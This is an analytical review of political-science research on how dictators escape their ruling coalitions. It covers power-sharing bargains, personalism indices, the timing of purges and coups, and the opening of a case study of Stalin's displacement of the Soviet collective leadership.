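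More than one limit on the ruler's power can keep the peace, but the two sides have to agree on which one applies. If the opposition expects the ruler to grab everything, it will attack, and if he expects an attack, he has no reason to hold back. Suspicion can therefore cause a conflict even when a peaceful agreement was available. Luo cites research by Meng and Paine finding that regimes founded by rebels were more likely to share power, and suggests that fighting on the same side had helped their members trust one another. Stricter limits on the ruler make such a conflict more likely, so allies who want to be sure of peace have to allow him more power than the minimum.

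In Svolik's account, better information would help a ruler's allies, because they could punish each violation before it was too late. In Luo's model, the allies already have perfect information about the ruler's strength, but they can still end up fighting him because he can't commit to staying as weak as he is.

### Sharing power also arms the allies

In the models so far, the allies' ability to rebel restrains the leader, but it can also give him a reason not to share power with them. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, points out that a cabinet post or a military command gives an ally both a share of the spoils and a means of attacking the leader. A power-sharing agreement in Chad in 1979 divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The defence minister then used his troops to attack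 the government, and he had won by 1982. African leaders often keep the defence ministry for themselves or give it to members of their own party. Members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government stage coups more often than members of excluded groups, and succeed more often.

In Paine's model, a ruler can buy off an opponent with temporary favours or a permanent share of power. Temporary favours may not be enough, because the opponent knows they will stop when he is no longer dangerous. A permanent share solves that problem but makes him more likely to win if he revolts, and he can't credibly promise the ruler not to use his new strength.

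Another invented example shows why a ruler might choose to fight. The spoils are worth 100, and a fight would destroy a tenth of them. If the ruler has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, fighting is worth 63 to him and 27 to his opponent. Both would do better if they split the spoils 70 to 30. But if the only lasting way to deliver the 30 is to hand over regiments that raise the opponent's chance of winning to 60 per cent, the opponent can then demand at least 54, his expected gain from fighting. That would leave the ruler with 46 at most, less than the 63 he can expect from fighting now.

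Paine assumes that a ruler wants to consume as much as he can over his lifetime and will risk being overthrown to do so, whereas a common assumption is that rulers put survival in office above everything else. The ruler also risks revolt by delaying. An opponent who expects a generous deal later may accept small favours for now, and the ruler may keep postponing the deal until one of the delays ends in revolt.

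Arming the allies can also hold a bargain together. A ruler may be able to go back on his word, for instance by reshuffling ministers or closing parliament, but he has fewer opportunities to do so when his allies have their own troops. Whether this secures peace depends on whether the added strength is more useful for defending a share of power or for seizing all of it, and on whether the ruler will still agree to give his allies that strength. The allies are therefore safest with forces that can resist a purge but would be of little use in a coup, though few offices in a capital city provide the first ability without the second.

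In a newly formed ruling group, this mostly helps explain the leader's motive. He didn't choose to arm the generals and party bosses who helped him to power, because they already had weapons. But he may still reason like Paine's ruler and try to disarm them before they use their position against him, even if he doesn't much want personal power.

### A sequence of moves

In Svolik's account, the allies make most of the important decisions, and the leader gains power when they fail to notice what he is doing or notice and hesitate. Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, objects that this makes a dictator's rise look like a product of luck and other people's negligence. Svolik's account also does not easily explain leaders who began under strong parties or established colleagues and still escaped their control. In Cheung's view, "dictators play chess, not blackjack".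 A leader makes the small move available to him, which makes a more disruptive one possible. Cheung calls this process strategic path dependence.

Cheung illustrates this with Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister of Malaysia. His party, the United Malays National Organisation, had coherent rules and an oligarchic leadership, and had long supported candidates without letting any of them overpower it. From the mid-1980s Mahathir placed his own people in posts, changed the party's rules and set up alternative channels for making policy. By 1997–99 he was strong enough to survive a financial and political crisis through repression and to depose his deputy and main challenger. The party's strength slowed him down but didn't stop him. Cheung also compares Anwar Sadat, who faced strong constraints when he took over in Egypt, with Saddam Hussein, who faced weak ones in Iraq.

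To test the idea more widely, Cheung built a dataset of 386 authoritarian leaders from 1946 to 2004 and sorted their actions into three main strategies for gaining power. Cheung then used a Markov transition model to estimate how likely leaders were to move from one strategy to another, and found that a leader's next strategy clearly depended on his current one, more than outside conditions alone could explain. If leaders simply reacted to events, the current strategy should do little to predict the next once those conditions are taken into account.

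The finding shows a pattern in the order of moves, but it is weaker evidence that one move makes the next possible. A bold leader might use bold strategies throughout, and a leader whose army was growing more loyal would become more aggressive even if his earlier moves had contributed nothing. Case histories can provide better evidence by showing, for instance, that a leader could dismiss a minister only after he had gained control of appointments.

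Cheung's disagreement with Svolik is limited. Both describe leaders who advance by small gains that make later ones safer, and both see rebellion by the elite as the main obstacle. Svolik's model treats power as a single quantity, while Cheung also explains which gains a leader pursues and in what order. A leader can choose a first step that looks harmless, or one that harms only a colleague whom the others dislike, so he may have arranged his allies' failure to react.

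The models differ more sharply over how much protection a strong group of allies has. In Svolik's account, allies who can still remove their leader should usually do so once they see him trying to escape their control. Mahathir changed rules and filled posts over more than a decade, and his colleagues almost certainly noticed some of it. Malaysia is an imperfect test because its politicians fought with votes and lawsuits and did not expect to be shot if a challenge failed. But if allies can see a leader gaining power and still not stop him, better information would protect them less than Boix and Svolik's argument about committees implies. They would also need to agree in advance on which small step they will treat as grounds for removing him.

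## How often ruling groups end with one ruler

Svolik expects personal autocracy to be rare but to appear in every kind of dictatorship. How rare it has been since 1946 depends on whether one counts ruling groups, leaders or years.

In a hypothetical set of ten groups that seize power, nine fall after two years. Each of the nine has had only one leader, who never dominated his colleagues. The tenth group lasts 42 years. Its first leader shares power for two years, and his successor dominates the group for the remaining 40. One group in ten produces a dominant ruler, and one leader in eleven becomes one, but that leader rules for two-thirds of the total years of dictatorship.

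The share of groups is the closest measure of the risk facing a small group that has just taken power, because its members have reason to worry about anyone who might come to dominate them, whether he is the first leader or the third. The share of leaders understates that risk when a group has several leaders in a row. The share of years mostly reflects how long dominant rulers last.

### Leaders removed by their own side

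Svolik found that insiders removed 68 per cent of the leaders who were forced out, and the thirteen cases he could not classify barely change this figure. The share would be 65 per cent if insiders removed none of the thirteen and 69 per cent if they removed them all. Removals by insiders still outnumber the other kinds of exit when Svolik leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024) reports a similar figure from Archigos, a separate database of political leaders, in which coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, or 66 per cent. Archigos also covers democracies, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

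These numbers are evidence against the idea that ruling groups inevitably narrow to one person, since each of the 205 leaders still had people around him who could remove him when he fell. But they don't show how often ruling groups do narrow to one person. They leave out rulers who died in office, and they count every removal alike, although a removal can be a step towards one-man rule. Svolik's examples of rebellions by allies include the Corrective Revolution of 1970, which brought Hafez al-Asad's faction of the Baath Party to power in Syria. A tally of exits would count it as a case of insiders removing a leader, but Asad spent his last years eliminating potential challengers to his son's succession, and his son became president after him.

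Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set* identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and compares how often leaders and whole regimes fell. In military regimes, between 16 and 20 per cent of leaders lost office each year, depending on the source for leaders' dates, while about 13 per cent of the regimes ended. In monarchies, the rates were about 5 per cent for leaders and 2 per cent for regimes. Across all types, the regime survived its leader's fall about half the time.

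In personalist dictatorships, where one man has discretion over policy and appointments, leaders and regimes fall at similar rates. Successions within the regime, such as the one from father to son in Haiti's Duvalier dictatorship, are less common than in other dictatorships. A group that has narrowed to one ruler therefore often loses power when he does. But this pattern may partly result from how the data set classifies regimes. It gives each regime one type for its whole life, so a party that outlived its strongman and returned to collective rule would probably count as a party regime even during his rule.

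### A scale of personal power

Svolik objected that sorting dictatorships into fixed types makes it hard to date a change from military or party rule to personal rule, because each type measures a different aspect of a dictatorship. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* instead estimates party dominance, military rule and personalism as three separate dimensions that change over time. This approach allows for personal rule to grow inside a regime that still has a strong party.

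The personalism index that Geddes, Wright and Frantz use in *How Dictatorships Work* draws on eight indicators, which coders fill in for every country and year from 1946 to 2010. Four concern the government and the party:

- access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader;
- the leader created a new support party after taking power;
- he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
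- that committee is absent or merely approves his decisions.

The other four concern the security forces:

- he personally controls the security apparatus;
- he promotes officers who are loyal to him or belong to his own group, or forces others to retire;
- he has created a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or new security force loyal to himself;
- he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

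Adding up the yes answers would treat every indicator as equally informative. The index uses a two-parameter item response model instead, a method also used to score examinations whose questions differ in difficulty. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, set out the general form for a related index. For a yes-or-no indicator *j*, the probability of a yes is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(δⱼ + βⱼθ)),

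where θ is the leader's level of personalism in that year, δⱼ reflects how common the indicator is, and βⱼ reflects how sharply it separates personalist leaders from others. The model estimates all three from the pattern of answers.

In an invented example, loyal promotions have δ = 1 and β = 1, and the killing or jailing of officers has δ = −1 and β = 2. A leader with θ = −1 then has a 50 per cent chance of a yes on promotions and a 5 per cent chance of a yes on killing or jailing. For a leader with θ = 1, the chances are 88 and 73 per cent. Loyal promotions are therefore weak evidence of which kind of leader he is, while the killing or jailing of officers is strong evidence that he has the higher θ. The finished index runs from 0 to 1, with an average of about 0.37.

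No score on this scale marks the point at which allies can no longer remove their leader. The indicators record visible acts, so a leader whose colleagues defer to him for other reasons can score low. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 25 years after independence, has the lowest average score in the data, 0. The dates can also be doubtful. The data date Mao's personal control of China's security forces to 1964, but the historians whom Svolik cites see a change in 1958, when Mao went from listening to interests within the system to overriding them.

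### How quickly leaders accumulate power

In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda examine the components of the personalism index separately, using a sample of 466 leaders, to see which moves leaders make and in what order. Average personalism rises rapidly in a leader's first years and levels off after about twenty, but half of all leaders are out of power within five years. The later averages therefore cover only the leaders who lasted, and some of the later rise may come from weaker leaders dropping out of the sample.

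Most leaders begin with appointments. In their first move against the military's independence, 139 leaders only promoted loyal officers, and 84 per cent of these did so in their first year. Another 42 began by taking personal control of the security apparatus. Only seven began by jailing or killing officers without taking other steps, and they lasted 3.7 years on average. A further 43 combined such purges with promoting loyal officers. On the civilian side, 166 leaders began by making office depend on loyalty, 83 per cent of them in their first year.

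Leaders who purged officers as a separate second move did so about six years after the first and stayed in office for 16 years on average. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges have been more effective as a second step. Their comparison can't establish this, because only leaders who had already survived for several years could make a second move that late, and those who fell earlier are excluded. The order of moves is better evidence, and it fits Cheung's argument that leaders start with steps that provoke little resistance. It also means that allies who wait for the first arrest before acting are usually too late to oppose the earlier appointments.

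High personalism tends to come later than the first appointments. Twenty-eight leaders demanded loyalty from officials and then founded a party, on average six years later. Their personalism scores averaged 0.61 over their whole time in office. Fidel Castro moved faster, making loyalty appointments in 1959 and merging Cuba's revolutionary factions into a single organisation under his leadership in 1961.

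### Parties, armies and factions

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Power Concentration*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, expect a leader to personalise power further when the group that seized it is divided into factions. Members of a united group can threaten the leader together, but in a divided group he can bargain with each faction separately, and the factions compete until each accepts less for its support. This is the coordination problem in Boix and Svolik's model, with the divisions already in place when the group takes power.

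The tables in *Personalism in Dictatorships* don't test the argument, because they sort leaders by their first move rather than by the unity of their group. They do show that personalism varies a good deal among party-led regimes. Leaders whose first civilian move was to reduce the party to a rubber stamp averaged 0.45 on personalism, while those who began by taking over appointments to the party's executive committee averaged 0.26. Most leaders in both groups led party regimes. Officers who take power without a party can found one, as Park Chung-hee did in South Korea soon after his 1961 coup. Founding a party doesn't by itself make a strongman, since leaders who began that way mostly ran military regimes and averaged 0.31.

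The way the index is built would also complicate a direct comparison of army-led and party-led groups. A junta with no party gets a yes for lacking an executive committee, even if its officers decide everything together. A leader who inherits a party and keeps it can't get a yes for creating one. A junta could therefore score as more personalist than an equally collegial party-led group.

How the group took power also matters. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite Anne Meng's argument that founding presidents after independence are unlikely to accept binding institutions because they are popular, and that coup leaders are unlikely to accept them because they control the security forces. Regimes that began as rebellions appear less prone to power grabs. Resources from outside the group can also weaken its hold on the leader. Matthew Fails found that rising oil income led to more personalism, perhaps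 because a leader who can buy support with oil revenue needs his original partners less.

### An estimate from the published counts

By a rough estimate from Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's counts, about 298 of the 466 leaders in their sample, or 64 per cent, made at least two of the eight moves. About 75 made only one, and 93 made none. Of those 93, Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years and Sangoulé Lamizana led Burkina Faso for 14, but the other 91 lasted 2.7 years on average.

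Two moves are a weak test of dominance. A stricter test is whether a leader acted against both the party or government and the security forces. Of all the leaders, 231 made no move on the civilian side, 113 made none on the military side and 93 made none on either, which leaves 215, or 46 per cent, who made at least one on each. The allies of many of these leaders could still have removed them, so the figure is better treated as a rough upper limit on the share who were dominant. It is rough because the test excludes a few rulers, such as King Faisal of Saudi Arabia, who made every military move but no civilian one.

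At least 78 leaders, or 17 per cent of the sample, led regimes that Geddes and colleagues class as personalist. This count is based on Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's tables, which give leaders' regime types by their first civilian move. Of the 166 who began with loyalty appointments, 44 per cent (73) led personalist regimes, as did 29 per cent (five) of the 17 who began by creating a party. The true number is probably higher, since the tables leave out leaders who made several civilian moves at once or none at all.

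| Measure of dominance | Leaders | Share of 466 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Led a personalist regime, incomplete count | 78 | 17% |
| Moved against both civilian and military institutions | 215 | 46% |
| Made at least two moves of any kind | about 298 | 64% |

A reasonable range for leaders is therefore 17 to 46 per cent. The rate for groups could be higher, because a group counts if even one of its leaders became dominant. If each leader led a different one of the 280 regimes, the 78 would account for 28 per cent of regimes and the 215 for 77 per cent. Both figures fall if some regimes had several such leaders. They also assume that the leaders come from the same 280 regimes, some of which began when an elected government turned authoritarian rather than with a seizure of power.

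Calculating the rate directly requires a count of the seizure groups in which at least one leader passed a stated level of personalism. Repeating the count at other levels would show how much the rate depends on the level chosen. Without these counts, the evidence is compatible with anything from about a quarter of groups to well over half. Even a quarter seems high for something Svolik calls "rare", though his definition of an established autocrat is stricter than either test.

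### The rise of personalism

The share of dictatorships that were personalist grew steadily after 1946, and by 2010 they rivalled dominant-party regimes as the most common type. Geddes and colleagues link part of this change to the Cold War, when both superpowers supported dictatorships for strategic reasons. Dominant-party regimes declined by about half when the Cold War ended, and military regimes had been declining since the 1980s.

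The personalist share of dictatorships can grow even if ruling groups don't narrow more often than they used to, because it also rises when party regimes collapse and personalist ones survive. The average score on the personalism index, which rose more or less steadily between 1950 and 2010, can rise for the same reason. Regimes that changed while they stayed in power are clearer evidence of narrowing. Frantz and colleagues describe China under Xi Jinping as a formerly collegial regime that has moved towards personal rule, and they name Daniel Ortega's Nicaragua and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Turkey as countries where strongmen have consolidated control. Much of this happened after the last year covered by the index for dictatorships.

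### Which cases enter the count

An estimate of how often ruling groups end with one ruler would be too high if it were based only on famous cases. Such cases also distort the picture of how leaders deal with their colleagues, because moving a rival to another ministry attracts less attention than having him shot. Baturo and Olar (2026) measured dismissals and reshuffles in autocracies and communist politburos and concluded that autocrats stay in power through more mundane management of the elite than accounts centred on conflict suggest.

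Data sets can also over-represent groups that survive. The original 1999 version of Geddes's data included only regimes that lasted three years or more. If 40 of 100 lasting groups produce a dominant ruler, the rate is 40 per cent, but adding 50 short-lived groups that produced none lowers it to 27 per cent. The later version restored some of the omitted years but still leaves out countries with a million people or fewer.

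Whether to count short-lived groups when calculating this rate depends on what the rate is used for. If another army faction overthrows a junta after a year, there is no way to know whether the junta would have narrowed, so counting it as a case of successful power-sharing would be misleading. Groups that lasted are probably the better comparison for a group that no outsider could overthrow, and the rate among them is likely to be higher. Regimes still in power when the data end create a similar problem, since some may narrow later.

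The rules for dividing regimes also affect the count. Geddes and colleagues treat Paul Biya's government in Cameroon as a new regime, so they don't count his concentration of power as something that happened to the coalition he inherited, even though it did happen to that coalition's members.

Circular measurement is a harder problem to fix. One of the eight indicators is the killing or jailing of officers, and Geddes and colleagues also used that information to separate personalist regimes from military ones. If a study then found that purges were more common under personalist leaders, the result would partly reflect the coding rule. The index of personalism in democracies avoids much of this problem because eight of its ten items describe the leader's career before he took office, such as whether he had founded his own party. But those eight items can't measure how much power a leader gains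 once he is in office, which a study of narrowing has to track. Researchers who want to know whether purges produce one-man rule can instead leave the purge indicator out of the index and check whether the relationship still holds. Even then, a coder who knows that a leader shot his rivals may be quicker to judge that his party had become a rubber stamp.

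## When rulers purge, whom they remove and what follows

The personalism index tracks how much power a ruler has gained over his allies, but researchers have to date the purges to learn why he turned on those allies when he did. The timing matters because a purge can provoke the coup the ruler fears. In 1999 Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours it had arrested Sharif and taken over the main state buildings. Sudduth (2016) gives several such cases in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, including Idi Amin's overthrow of the Ugandan president who had tried to undermine him, and asks why any ruler would take the risk.

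### Purging while the allies are weak

Sudduth objects to many scholars' assumption that rulers purge when the danger of a coup is greatest, because a purge is also most likely to backfire then. Svolik's explanation, that rulers gain power when their allies fail to notice, also fits purges poorly, because most are public. Kim Jong-un, for example, dismissed his uncle, Chang Song-Thaek, in front of a party meeting.

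In Sudduth's model, a coup would succeed with probability p₁ today and p₂ later if the ruler left his allies alone. A purge of intensity c lowers the later probability to p₂/(1 + c). It has no immediate effect, since dismissed officers keep their followers for a while, as Musharraf did. The allies therefore compare their chances today with their chances after the purge, and they put up with it as long as

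c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding today but would have a 50 per cent chance next year. The ruler can then purge up to an intensity of 1.5, which cuts next year's chance to 20 per cent. The allies gain nothing by striking now, so they wait, and their temporary weakness becomes lasting. If the allies were temporarily strong instead, they would not wait, and the ruler could not purge safely.

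Sudduth argues that a ruler's allies are unusually weak just after a successful coup. The coup has just shown that enough armed men support him, so officers who might otherwise join a plot expect it to fail. That information goes out of date as loyalties change. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three officers from the group that had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him and Nimeiry's forces defeated it.

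To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports on 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003. A year counted as a purge year if the leader dismissed, replaced or demoted officers or security chiefs who were popular rivals, critics or suspected plotters. About one year in ten was a purge year. In their first year, leaders who had come to power by coup had about three times the odds of purging as other leaders. By the sixth year the ratio had fallen to about 1.4 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Coup leaders' odds of losing office to a coup in their first year were about a third of other leaders' odds, an advantage that lasted roughly three years.

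Punishing the losing side does not fully explain these new rulers' purges. Sudduth left out officers who had fought against the coup, and the pattern held when she also dropped purges of people close to the old government from the data. The pattern also qualifies Svolik's account, in which a leader's allies are most dangerous to him early on. That seems true of leaders who came to power in other ways, but coup leaders are relatively safe at first.

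Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, add that leaders who overthrew a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who emerged from an irregular reshuffle at the top. They argue that a show of strength mainly deters outsiders, who would have to defeat the leader's supporters, and does much less to stop an insider who persuades those supporters to change sides. Since the victims of a purge are insiders, a new ruler may be less protected against them than against everyone else.

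A second test in Sudduth's study compares each leader's estimated risk of a coup with the usual risk in his country. Each percentage point below the usual level raised the odds of a purge by about 8 to 11 per cent. This support is weaker than it appears because Sudduth estimated the risk partly from how the leader took power and how long he had ruled, which the first test also used. The purge data also depend on judgements about motive, which are difficult if, as Baturo and Olar maintain, rulers move colleagues for many mundane reasons. Sudduth also had to drop ten countries, including North Korea and Afghanistan, because news coverage of them was too poor.

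### After a failed plot

A failed coup gives a ruler another opportunity. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, compared personalism scores before and after 139 failed coups, using data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. Scores rose by an average of 0.009 in years without a coup attempt and 0.06 in years when the ruler survived one. When they compared the three years on either side of a failed coup and controlled for other differences, the estimated rise ranged from about 0.07 to 0.14, and most of it came within two years. Estimates over rulers' whole time in office were smaller, at 0.04 to 0.06 with the same controls, and mostly hard to distinguish from zero.

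Rulers naturally punish plotters, and that alone raises the rulers' scores, so Timoneda and colleagues repeated the test without the purge indicator. Rulers' control over the security forces still rose clearly. Their control over the party rose less, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

They also ran placebo tests, applying the same method to failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars, which should not have the same effect. Both can frighten a ruler and give him a pretext for seizing more power, but neither led to a strong rise in personalism in the short term. They argue that a coup attempt differs because it forces members of the regime to take sides openly. The ruler learns whom to remove, and those who stayed loyal learn that a rival faction might have displaced them. These loyalists may then accept measures that protect the ruler because the same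 measures protect their own positions. The contrast supports this explanation only if the placebo estimates are precise enough to rule out a similar rise. Assassination attempts are also an imperfect placebo, because some assassins come from inside the regime.

Another test compared 23 rulers who survived a coup attempt with a weighted mix of rulers who had similar scores beforehand but later fell to a coup. A year after the attempt, the survivors scored 0.06 higher. The method treats a coup's success as largely luck. If an army that defeats a coup is also easier to bring under personal control, some of that gap would have appeared anyway.

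Algeria shows how a purge can provoke a coup attempt, and how a failed coup can lead to a further purge. Houari Boumédiène took power in 1965 and ruled with a 26-member Council of the Revolution. Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who had succeeded him as army commander, gradually became dominant in the council. Boumédiène stopped convening it and made decisions in his cabinet, where he had a majority. When Zbiri protested, Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five council members on 10 December 1967. Zbiri attempted a coup four days later, but loyal police and air force units turned back his tanks. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took personal command of the armed forces. By 1970 the council had only 14 members.

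Boumédiène had thus begun to narrow the group before the coup. Timoneda and colleagues found no general rise in personalism before failed coups, which suggests that Algeria was unusual in this respect. But their scores are annual and cannot separate the dismissals of 10 December from the measures that followed the coup a few days later.

Sudduth's finding that rulers purge when the danger to them is low is compatible with rulers gaining power sharply after an attempted coup, because their allies temporarily can't hit back in either situation. After a successful coup, the allies have just seen how much armed support the new ruler has. After a failed one, the plotters are dead, in prison or in hiding, and everyone else is anxious to look loyal. Sudduth's estimates support this, since leaders who had already survived a coup attempt had about twice the odds of purging in a given year. The first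 few years are therefore dangerous for members of a group that has just seized power, and the danger returns whenever some of them try to remove the leader and fail.

A failed coup does not always show that the ruler is strong, however. Timoneda and colleagues quote the political scientists Easton and Siverson, who point out that plots often fail because of incompetence, poor planning or bad luck. The plotters' exposure may matter more than what others learn about the ruler's strength.

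### How often a purge backfires

The Algerian coup failed and the Pakistani one succeeded, but individual cases cannot show how often purges bring down the rulers who order them. In Sudduth's data, the odds that a leader lost office to a coup were 50 to 60 per cent higher in years with a purge, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. It probably also understates the danger of a badly timed purge, because rulers who choose their moment well will fall less often than rulers who purge at random.

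A ruler who purges a rival but leaves him free may give him a chance to retaliate. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) describes how Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, expelled Interior Minister Nito Alves from the ruling party's Politburo in the 1970s but left him free during an investigation. Alves organised a coup, and his men killed seven hostages from the leadership before the coup collapsed. Neto then had Alves executed. Killing colleagues is also risky. An International Commission of Jurists report estimated that Francisco Macías Nguema, the ruler of Equatorial Guinea, had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, who feared that he would be next, overthrew him in 1979.

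Goldring and Matthews argue that prison is often the safest choice for a ruler, because a prisoner cannot easily plot, his followers drift to other patrons, and imprisonment alarms his colleagues less than an execution would. In their data, half of the purged founding members went to prison, compared with 18 per cent of the purged later entrants.

### Founders and plotters at greater risk

Goldring and Matthews found that founding members of ruling bodies were purged more often than later entrants, although their shared past might be expected to protect them. The study covered 572 members of sixteen ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet Politburo and several juntas. It counted a purge when a member was expelled from the body and lost all his other leadership posts. This happened to 46 of 145 founding members (32 per cent) and 45 of 427 later entrants (11 per cent).

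Their explanation is that founders are harder to control. A founder negotiated his position when the ruler needed him and could fill his ministry or command with his own people. He also knows from the original conspiracy which colleagues he can trust. A later appointee owes his seat to the ruler and usually inherits a staff that someone else chose.

Timing may explain part of the gap. Founders serve in a regime's early years, while the later entrants include people who joined established committees decades afterwards. If the early years are more violent, newcomers who arrived then might be nearly as likely to be purged as founders. The sample is also uneven. Goldring and Matthews chose the sixteen bodies for variety rather than at random, and 160 of the 572 people came from the Soviet Politburo. About two-thirds of the founders were not purged, although some of them lost office when the regime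 fell.

Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, looked more closely at groups that came to power by coup. They followed 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000, but only under each body's first leader. They expected leaders to spare men from the army and security services, whose help rulers needed against popular unrest and foreign enemies, unless those men had taken a leading part in the coup and so shown that they were willing to turn on a ruler. The numbers in this table are calculated from the totals and percentages they report.

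| Background and part in the coup | Members | Purged | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Army or security, leading plotter | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Army or security, minor part or none | 114 | 4 | 4% |
| Civilian, leading plotter | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Civilian, minor part or none | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Among men from the army and security services, leading plotters were almost five times as likely to be purged as the rest. The rate for civilian plotters is unreliable because only one of the nine was purged, and a second purge would have doubled it. All the rates are based on only 31 purges, and some ruling bodies lasted just a few weeks, which left little time to remove anyone.

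According to Goldring and Matthews, Bokobza and colleagues used data on individual cabinet ministers and found that after a failed coup, rulers were more likely to remove senior ministers and those in strategic posts such as defence. They tended to keep more loyal and longer-serving ministers. A study of ministers can miss the most important purges when a party committee holds the real power, as in the Soviet Union.

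Together, these studies suggest that a member's ability to remove the ruler puts him at risk, even if he has shown no wish to use it. Similarly, groups of nearly equal members in the game of expulsion drop their strongest. Real rulers face an extra difficulty, because the colleagues they most want to remove are often the ones best able to fight back. This would explain why the timing of a purge matters so much.

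### Whether purges keep rulers in power

Goldring and Matthews cite Easton and Siverson for initial evidence that purges help dictators stay in office longer. But rulers choose whether to purge, and those who do may already have been more secure. In a hypothetical case, strong rulers have a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year and weak ones a 20 per cent chance, whether or not they purge, and only the strong ones dare to purge. The rulers who purge would then last 20 years on average and the others five, even though the purges had no effect. A fair test would compare rulers who were equally secure beforehand, but researchers cannot observe that security directly.

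The same problem affects claims that purges create one-man rule. The World (2022), reporting on research into Xi Jinping's rise, describes his anti-corruption purges as a result of power he had already concentrated, not its cause. Sudduth likewise argues that a ruler who can organise a large, violent purge must already control the police who carry it out. Small early dismissals are therefore better evidence of how a ruler frees himself from his allies' control than the mass arrests that may come later.

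Timoneda and colleagues doubt that purges alone can secure a ruler for long. An extensive purge can alienate the remaining allies and may miss some conspirators. In the paper's case histories, the rulers who gained most also changed who controlled the troops. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone survived a coup attempt in March 1971 that forced him into hiding. Within days he had brought in soldiers from neighbouring Guinea to protect him, and he paid his own loyal soldiers to disarm. Eleven days after the attempt he proposed a new paramilitary force, and by the end of April a constitution had made him executive president. He ruled until 1985, when he handed power to a successor he had chosen.

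In Sudduth's data, each earlier purge by the same leader was also associated with about 10 per cent higher odds of a new one, though the estimate is only weakly significant. That counts against the idea that rulers purge until they feel safe and then stop. Each purge may make the next one easier, or some rulers may simply be more inclined to purge than others.

### Why strong allies fail to resist

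Some purges succeed even when the ruling coalition has the capacity to push back against the dictator. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) treats the coalition's response as a collective action problem, in which each ally would rather leave the risk to the others.

Game theorists study a simple version of this problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of a ruler's allies could stop him. Each loses 100 if nobody acts, and acting costs 20. A sole ally would always act. If there are n allies who cannot coordinate, each acts with a probability p that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, so that

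(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 20/100.

With two allies, each acts to stop the leader 80 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither acts is 4 per cent. With ten, each acts about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 17 per cent. Adding powerful members to a ruling group can therefore make the leader safer, even if all of them want to stop him.

A single ally can rarely stop a ruler, and potential rebels have to worry that the others will side against them. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that allies who lack cohesion may have little influence over a dictator even if he shares power widely. Earlier work had assumed that sharing more power would make it easier for them to coordinate. Allies may fail to resist because each is waiting for somebody else to act or because they distrust one another. A smaller group would help with the first problem but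 do little about distrust. It is hard for outsiders to tell which problem is present, since in both cases the allies do nothing when the ruler begins a purge.

Benin's junta shows how a ruler can remove officers one at a time when they act separately. The junta took power in 1972 under Mathieu Kérékou, and two officers from the south, Michel Aikpé and Janvier Assogba, held important ministries. Assogba led an ill-prepared attack in January 1975 and went to prison. That June, Kérékou purged Aikpé, the popular interior minister, whose faction he regarded as a continuing threat. The regime justified shooting Aikpé by claiming that he had been having an affair with Kérékou's wife. By the end of the year, Kérékou's personalism score had risen from 0.23 to 0.65. The two ministers might have stood a better chance together, although each may have had good reason not to trust the other.

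### Plots and purges that leave no record

Rulers have good reason to stage or exaggerate coup attempts, because an attempt can justify a purge they have already planned. The data will then show a failed coup followed by a gain in power, and the coup will look like the cause. Sudduth checked whether accounts of purges had support beyond the government's own claims. Coup data sets also require an overt attempt, which should exclude most plots that were only alleged. But a ruler who learns of a real conspiracy can let it go ahead so that he can crush it, and the result looks the same as a coup that surprised him.

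Secret plots create the opposite error. If the police arrest conspirators before any troops move, no coup attempt appears in the data and the arrests look unprovoked. Some purges in seemingly safe years may have been responses to serious threats. This matters most for Sudduth's argument, because Sudduth estimates coup risk from general conditions, which do not include what the ruler's informers told him.

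Purges that a ruler wanted but did not dare to carry out are even harder to count. A year without a purge may mean that strong allies deterred the ruler, that he trusted his colleagues, or that he had nobody left worth removing. Private papers or colleagues' later testimony sometimes reveal that a leader considered a purge and gave up the idea, but such evidence survives for only a few regimes.

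## How Stalin displaced a collective leadership, 1922 to 1953

The Soviet Union is one of the few regimes that left such evidence, because its collapse in 1991 opened most of the party and state archives to historians. Its ruling group narrowed in two stages. From 1923 to 1930, Stalin and a changing set of allies outvoted his rivals and pushed them out of the leadership. Most of the killing came between 1936 and 1938, by which time those rivals had been powerless for years.

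| Member of the 1924 Politburo | Lost his seat | Died |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zinoviev | 1926 | 1936 |
| Kamenev | 1926 | 1936 |
| Trotsky | 1926 | 1940 |
| Bukharin | 1929 | 1938 |
| Tomsky | 1930 | 1936 |
| Rykov | 1930 | 1938 |

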